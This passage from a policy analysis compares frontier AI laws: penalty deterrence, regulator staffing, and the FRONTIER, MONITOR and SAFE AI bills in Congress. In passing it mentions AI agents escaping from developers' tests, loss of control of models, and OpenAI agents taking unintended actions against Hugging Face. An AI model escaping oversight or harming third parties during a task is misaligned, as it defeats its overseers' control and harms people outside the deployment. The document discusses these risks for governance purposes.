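where p is the chance that the company is caught and penalised, F is the penalty and G is what it gains from the breach. If the regulator sometimes penalises innocent companies, p has to be the difference between the chance for a guilty company and the chance for an innocent one. A regulator that penalises 30 per cent of offenders and 10 per cent of innocent companies deters only as well as one that catches 20 per cent of offenders and never makes a mistake. This matters most for capability rules, because test scores are noisy.

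New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, the same as California's, and $3 million for later ones. In the EU, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table applies these limits to an imaginary developer with annual revenue of $20 billion and a 20 per cent chance of being penalised.

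| | Maximum penalty | Equivalent in revenue | Largest gain it deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | $1 million | 26 minutes | $200,000 |
| **New York, repeat violation** | $3 million | 79 minutes | $600,000 |
| **EU** | $600 million | 11 days | $120 million |

Suppose the developer could make an extra $20 million by skipping some promised tests and releasing a model two weeks early. California's penalty for a single violation would not deter it, even if the state were certain to win. If the chance of being penalised were 20 per cent, the state would need to prove more than 100 violations for the penalties to deter the developer. The EU's maximum fine would deter it if the chance of being fined the full amount were above 3.3 per cent, though regulators often settle for less.

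The formula leaves out some of the harm a lawsuit could do to a company, such as exposing embarrassing documents, driving away customers and staff, and helping victims who sue after an accident. These harms probably matter more to a well-known developer than California's fine does. They matter least to a company that is short of money or close to losing the competition for customers, and such a company also has the most to gain from cutting corners.

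Legislators can raise F without increasing fines. Under Hadfield's proposal, commercial buyers would face penalties if they used an unregistered model, so the government could take a model off the market by suspending its registration. The export controls that shut down two Anthropic models for 18 days showed how much harm a loss of access can do. But a regulator will hesitate to shut down a model that hospitals and banks use every day, so it also needs penalties between a small fine and a shutdown.

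Raising p, the chance of detection, may be cheaper. If an inspector has a 10 per cent chance of examining each release and a developer skips the tests on 12 releases in a row, the inspector has a 72 per cent chance of catching it at least once. Employees can raise the chance of detection further. If 50 people know about a skipped test and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is about 40 per cent.

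That depends on people believing they can report safely. Koch (2026), who helps whistleblowers at AI companies, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that recent firings at OpenAI show the dangers of self-policing. Whatever the reasons for those firings, if employees came to expect retaliation and each one's chance of reporting fell to 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one would report would fall to about 5 per cent.

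### Regulators' powers and staff

The EU has the strongest powers to obtain evidence. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or through appointed experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer for withholding information or refusing access. Without that power, a developer could profit from hiding a breach whenever the penalty for withholding evidence was smaller than the penalty for the breach. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

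SB 53 does not assign any agency to routinely visit developers or repeat their tests. Singer and colleagues therefore want California to strengthen its system of outside evaluation. New York's new office could supervise developers more actively if it can hire staff with the necessary expertise.

A regulator would not need a very large staff to do these checks. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for just over 11 weeks, and included about 15 interviews. That is roughly 28 weeks of one person's work to answer one difficult question at one company. A regulator that wanted to investigate ten such questions a year at each of six developers would need about 1,700 weeks of work, or fewer than 40 full-time specialists, plus managers and lawyers. The European AI Office reported having more than 125 staff in 2025, but they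 also handle research funding, industrial policy and the rest of the AI Act.

Finding 40 suitable people is harder than paying for them. Developers compete for the same specialists, and so do evaluators, now that they have generous donors. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. The same few organisations also serve several sides. METR receives access and free computing from the major developers, assesses their risks and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. This spreads scarce knowledge quickly, but a regulator that relied on METR to judge a developer would have nobody equally skilled to check METR's work. Some of a regulator's specialists should therefore be its own employees, with limits on how soon they can join a company they have inspected.

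## Combining the targets in one law

Even a well-staffed regulator can enforce only what the law requires, and a law that targets only one of capabilities, uses or management processes leaves large gaps. The main federal bills of late 2026 therefore combine targets, though each combination fixes some faults and adds others.

### What each combination repairs

A law can use a model to decide which companies it covers, then regulate the whole company. Company-wide duties can address stolen training methods, sabotage by staff and risky internal use, none of which a test of the finished model would reveal. But a small difference in one model's computation can then decide whether a company has any of these duties. Under a threshold of 10^26 operations, a company with one model at 1.1 × 10^26 takes on duties for its whole business, while a company with ten models at 9 × 10^25 each has none, although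 it has used about eight times as much computation.

Careless drafting can also undo the benefit. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, requires a large developer's framework to cover "each frontier model", meaning each model above the 10^26 computation threshold. The framework doesn't have to cover an equally capable model that took less computation, even though the law covers its developer. Extending the framework to any model that matches a covered one on standard tests would fix this, but it would require more testing.

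Fixed capability limits can strengthen a duty to manage risk. The developer still plans, tests and keeps records, but must stop if a model crosses a limit the government has set. This deals with the main fault of process-based laws, that companies set their own standards. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* gives the example of Meta, whose framework called for safeguards only if a model had every ability needed for a particular attack, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic might act on partial signs. So one company could pause a model that another would release.

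With fixed limits, testing errors matter more. Suppose a law sets five limits, and each test wrongly fails a harmless model 5 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, 23 per cent of harmless models (1 − 0.95^5) will fail at least one test. Requiring a model to fail the same test twice before a stop takes effect would cut that to about 1 per cent. It would also let through a larger share of dangerous models, because a test that catches 90 per cent of them would catch only 81 per cent if two independent runs had to agree.

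Staff who know that a high score will halt a launch also have a reason to test less rigorously, much as German banks underestimated risk when their capital requirements depended on their own risk estimates. The process duty can help by specifying how hard evaluators must try and which records they must keep. The law also has to define which activities must stop, since halting release, internal use and training are very different burdens. Halting release alone does nothing about an agent that escapes from the developer's own tests.

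Use rules can cover whatever gets past these checks, including small distilled models and open-weight models from abroad. But they apply late, and they can duplicate work because a firm that builds a hiring tool may have to document risks that the frontier developer has already assessed. They also raise the difficult question of how much passing the federal tests should protect a developer in a lawsuit. Courts could sensibly treat a pass as evidence of care, but not as conclusive. If a pass were a complete defence, victims would have no remedy for dangers the tests missed, and if it carried no weight, developers would pay for the tests and still bear the full legal risk.

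### Three bills before Congress

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, including Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). The same day, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed in early December. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

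*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three bills it covers would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None of the bills would override stronger state laws. In the table, the FRONTIER Act's coverage tests and audit duties come from the bill's July version.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
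|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations; revenue and spending decide the heavier duties | Releasing an advanced model | Using a frontier model internally or releasing it |
| **Duty** | Publish and follow a framework; commission a yearly audit | Get approval first | Meet government safety standards; report incidents; keep to any growth limits |
| **Check** | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
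| **Sanction** | Government can block a dangerous model | No release without approval | Blocked release, emergency halts, civil penalties, liability to third parties |

The FRONTIER Act is mostly process-based. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the July version "a visibility bill at heart" and describes three tiers. Any developer above 10^26 operations must provide transparency and incident reports. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, must also register, publish a framework and have a yearly audit. For a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period, a licensed verification organisation must assess whether its safeguards are adequate.

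The July text defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a real standard, which the state laws lack, but it is lenient for profitable models. A model with expected benefits of $200 billion would pass even if it had a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, because the expected loss is $100 billion. The people who benefit may also not be the ones who bear the risk.

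Verification organisations would have good reason to be strict. One could lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short, unless it had found the fault and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. The yearly auditor is in a weaker position because the developer would choose it, although neither could have a financial interest in the other.

The bill improves on California's incident reporting. Loss of control of a frontier model and unauthorised access to its weights both count as critical safety incidents, even if nobody is hurt. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also includes help in developing a "cyber weapon", so it can cover a human-directed attack.

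Its method of updating the thresholds is much worse. The regulator must review the thresholds at least once every two years and consider advances in algorithms, but it may only raise them. A law meant to catch a known danger has to lower its thresholds as algorithms improve. The bill also does little to establish the regulator. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that one line in the July bill's definitions creates the post of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would then have to complete three sets of regulations within 180 days, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

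The November revision still sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. It drops the July bill's limited override of state laws, and that may have lost it Republican support. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

Under MONITOR, the government decides whether to license a model before its release. If the tests are inconclusive, a developer has to wait, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it can generally go ahead unless the government intervenes. Making developers wait is a strong protection when a model's weights couldn't be recalled after release, but it is burdensome for a routine update to a model already in use. A workable licence would need a quick route for small changes, with a clear test of which changes are small.

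SAFE goes further by having government staff test models before developers use them internally. It would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This liability rule fits the attack on Hugging Face well, because Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI and no way to inspect OpenAI's agents. The rule would do less for victims if a customer deliberately used a model to break into their systems.

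### Growth limits and an 18-month wait

SAFE is the first of these bills to address the speed of AI development directly. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Department of Commerce, require companies to set and stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development.

At the pace METR has measured, time horizons grow about tenfold a year, whereas a limit of one doubling every six months would allow only fourfold growth. To enforce the limit, CAISI would need a measure that stays reliable as models improve, but both time horizons and pretraining loss have known faults.

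Inputs such as computing power are easier to audit, but limiting them controls capabilities less tightly because algorithms keep improving. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, regulators would have to cut a limit on computation to about a sixth of its level each year to hold capabilities steady.

CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that anyone can define such a ban clearly. It is unclear, for example, whether the ban would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results. A regulator could avoid part of this problem by listing decisions that a person must make, such as starting a large training run. That rule would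 be enforceable, but it would provide little oversight if one person approved hundreds of an agent's proposals a day.

Lorica thinks it is more practical to make companies evaluate internal models before using them to develop their successors, but asks who would set the criteria. Under SAFE, the government would set the standards and run the tests with its own evaluators.

Most of SAFE would start 18 months after enactment. If METR's rate continued, time horizons would double five times in that period, from 27 hours to about 860, or roughly five months of full-time work. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but until evaluators were in place, the Secretary would mostly learn of a danger from the developer, a whistleblower or an accident. Some of the delay is reasonable, because CAISI has to write standards and hire people. Incident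 reporting and evaluator access don't depend on finished standards, though, and could start much sooner. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave large developers a year to publish their frameworks.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and safety advocates want

OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* favours a strong federal role, arguing that the government has resources no private company can replicate, such as classified intelligence and expertise in defending against biological and nuclear weapons. It notes that developers already work with CAISI on tests before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an annotated analysis of OpenAI's plan, explains that the tests would become mandatory but could not block a release. The tests would still be useful because officials would learn about a dangerous ability in time to warn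 hospitals and software makers, though they would need a separate power to stop the model.

Anthropic's proposal got a worse reception. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it arguably made dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. A new law can have that effect if it narrows powers the government already uses, such as the export controls that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June. Four days after the leak, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would rewrite part of the draft, so the draft is a poor guide to what Anthropic would support now.

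In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, set out three minimum demands: binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further. SAFE comes closest to meeting them, while the revised FRONTIER Act doesn't meet the first. The letter leaves open the hardest choices: which models a law should cover and how dangerous a model must be before the government stops it.

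### The advantage to incumbents

A common objection to all these plans is that they protect the companies already at the frontier. Compliance has fixed costs. A cost of $20 million a year would take about 6 per cent of the budget of a company that spends $350 million on AI development, but only 0.2 per cent of the budget of one that spends $10 billion. Delay can also hurt newcomers more, because an established company waiting for a licence can keep selling its previous model, while a newcomer may have nothing else to sell.

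Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act Strengthen Oversight*, from Congressman Obernolte's office, that tying coverage to large research spending leaves smaller innovators free to build. This is mostly true of the heavier duties, but under the July text, a small company that trained one model above 10^26 operations would still have to provide transparency and incident reports, whatever it spent.

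Growth limits could preserve the existing ranking of companies, and spending tiers don't solve that problem. Suppose the leading company's model has a time horizon of 24 hours and a rival's has one of six hours. At the current pace, the rival is about seven months behind. If each company may double its model's time horizon only once every six months, the rival is a year behind and can never catch up. Applying the limit only to the most capable models would let rivals close the gap, but it would also put more companies at the level the law was meant to make them approach slowly.

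OpenAI's plan and Anthropic's leaked draft do not look like attempts by big developers to get strict licensing that would keep out competitors. That is only weak evidence against the objection, because a company can also gain from moderate rules that it already meets. The objection applies most to licences and growth limits, and very little to a duty to report an escaped agent. Legislators could weaken it further by giving the regulator a deadline for each decision and paying for tests through a levy that rises with revenue.

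### One model under six rules

A hypothetical company spends $3 billion a year on AI development and has $2 billion in revenue. It trains its largest model to date with 6 × 10^25 operations and starts using it internally in March. In April, engineers notice that the model finds serious flaws in widely used software. The company wants to release the model in June, including in the EU. The table assumes that the process duty and the licence cover the model.

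| Rule | March: internal use starts | April: the model finds flaws | June: planned release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10^26 threshold** | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| **10^25 threshold (EU)** | The company should already have notified the European Commission, within two weeks of knowing the model would cross the line | It includes the finding in its assessment of systemic risk | It must have reduced the risk; if it follows the Code of Practice, it sends the AI Office a safety report first |
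| **Spending trigger ($1 billion a year)** | The law already covers the company | Any company-wide duties apply to the finding | The same duties apply to the release |
| **Use rule** | Staff may scan the company's own code | They may not try the flaws on other people's systems without permission | No duty to restrict the model; customers answer for their own attacks |
| **Process duty** | The company assesses internal use under its own framework | It compares the ability with its own threshold and chooses safeguards | It decides on release and publishes a summary of the risks that day |
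| **Release licence** | No duty | No duty until it applies | It submits the model for testing and waits for approval |

The result under the 10^26 threshold changes if the company has already trained a larger model, say with 2 × 10^26 operations. California's law would then cover the company as a large frontier developer, and the company would already have published a framework. But it could still release the new model without a transparency report, as Anthropic can with its Claude models below the threshold.

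The July version of the FRONTIER Act leads to much the same result. The company's $9 billion of spending over three years would make it "large", though not "very large", but the spending would count only if the company had trained that bigger model. Another 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would take the new model to the threshold and bring it under either law, so a company that wanted to avoid the duties would stop training just short of that.

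None of this affects whether the spending trigger covers the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text would have covered it from the start of the first year in which it planned to spend $1 billion. But the trigger doesn't determine what the company must do. If the law paired it with a duty to publish a framework, the company might write a careful document and release the model without restrictions in June. A fixed limit on hacking ability could instead force the company to supply the model only to vetted defenders until its safeguards held up.

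A release licence gives the government no control in March and the most in June, so staff and internal agents could use a model with serious hacking skills for three months before any outsider had tested it. SAFE's evaluators would test the model before internal use began and might find those skills before the engineers did. Either bill would apply to this model only if its definition of a covered model included one trained with 6 × 10^25 operations.

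None of the six rules alone requires the company to tell the software's makers about the flaws, which is the most urgent step in April. Other companies' models may find the same flaws within months, and a criminal could then exploit them without using this company's model. A law could require developers to report serious flaws privately to whoever can fix them, within days of confirming them, whether or not they release the model. A large batch would need an order of priority, because a volunteer who maintains a free program can't repair 300 flaws in a week.
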